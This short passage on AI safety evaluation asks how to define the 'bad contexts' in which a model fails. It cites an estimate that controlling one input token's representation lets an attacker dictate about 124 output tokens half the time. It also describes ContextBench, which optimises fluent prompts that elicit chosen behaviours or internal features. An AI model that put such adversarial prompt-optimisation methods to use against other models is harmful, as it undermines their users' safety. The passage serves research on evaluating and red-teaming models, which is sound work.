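Bad contexts may instead be too easy to find. With enough optimisation, an attacker can get many models to say almost anything. A commenter on the post cites an estimate that an attacker who can choose the numerical representation of a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If every such jailbreak counts as a failure, nearly all models have a large failure set, and its size can't distinguish a model that would betray its users from one that can merely be tricked. The post suggests that there is a sensible notion of bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks, but doesn't define it.

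Natural wording is a partial test of a failing prompt, since a fluent prompt is more likely to resemble something a user would write. *ContextBench* measures how strongly a modified prompt brings out a chosen behaviour or internal feature, and how fluently it reads. Existing methods struggled to do both. The researchers improved one that edits a prompt token by token, using a language model to help with the edits or a diffusion model to fill in parts of the text. Finding a fluent prompt still gives the critic only a witness.
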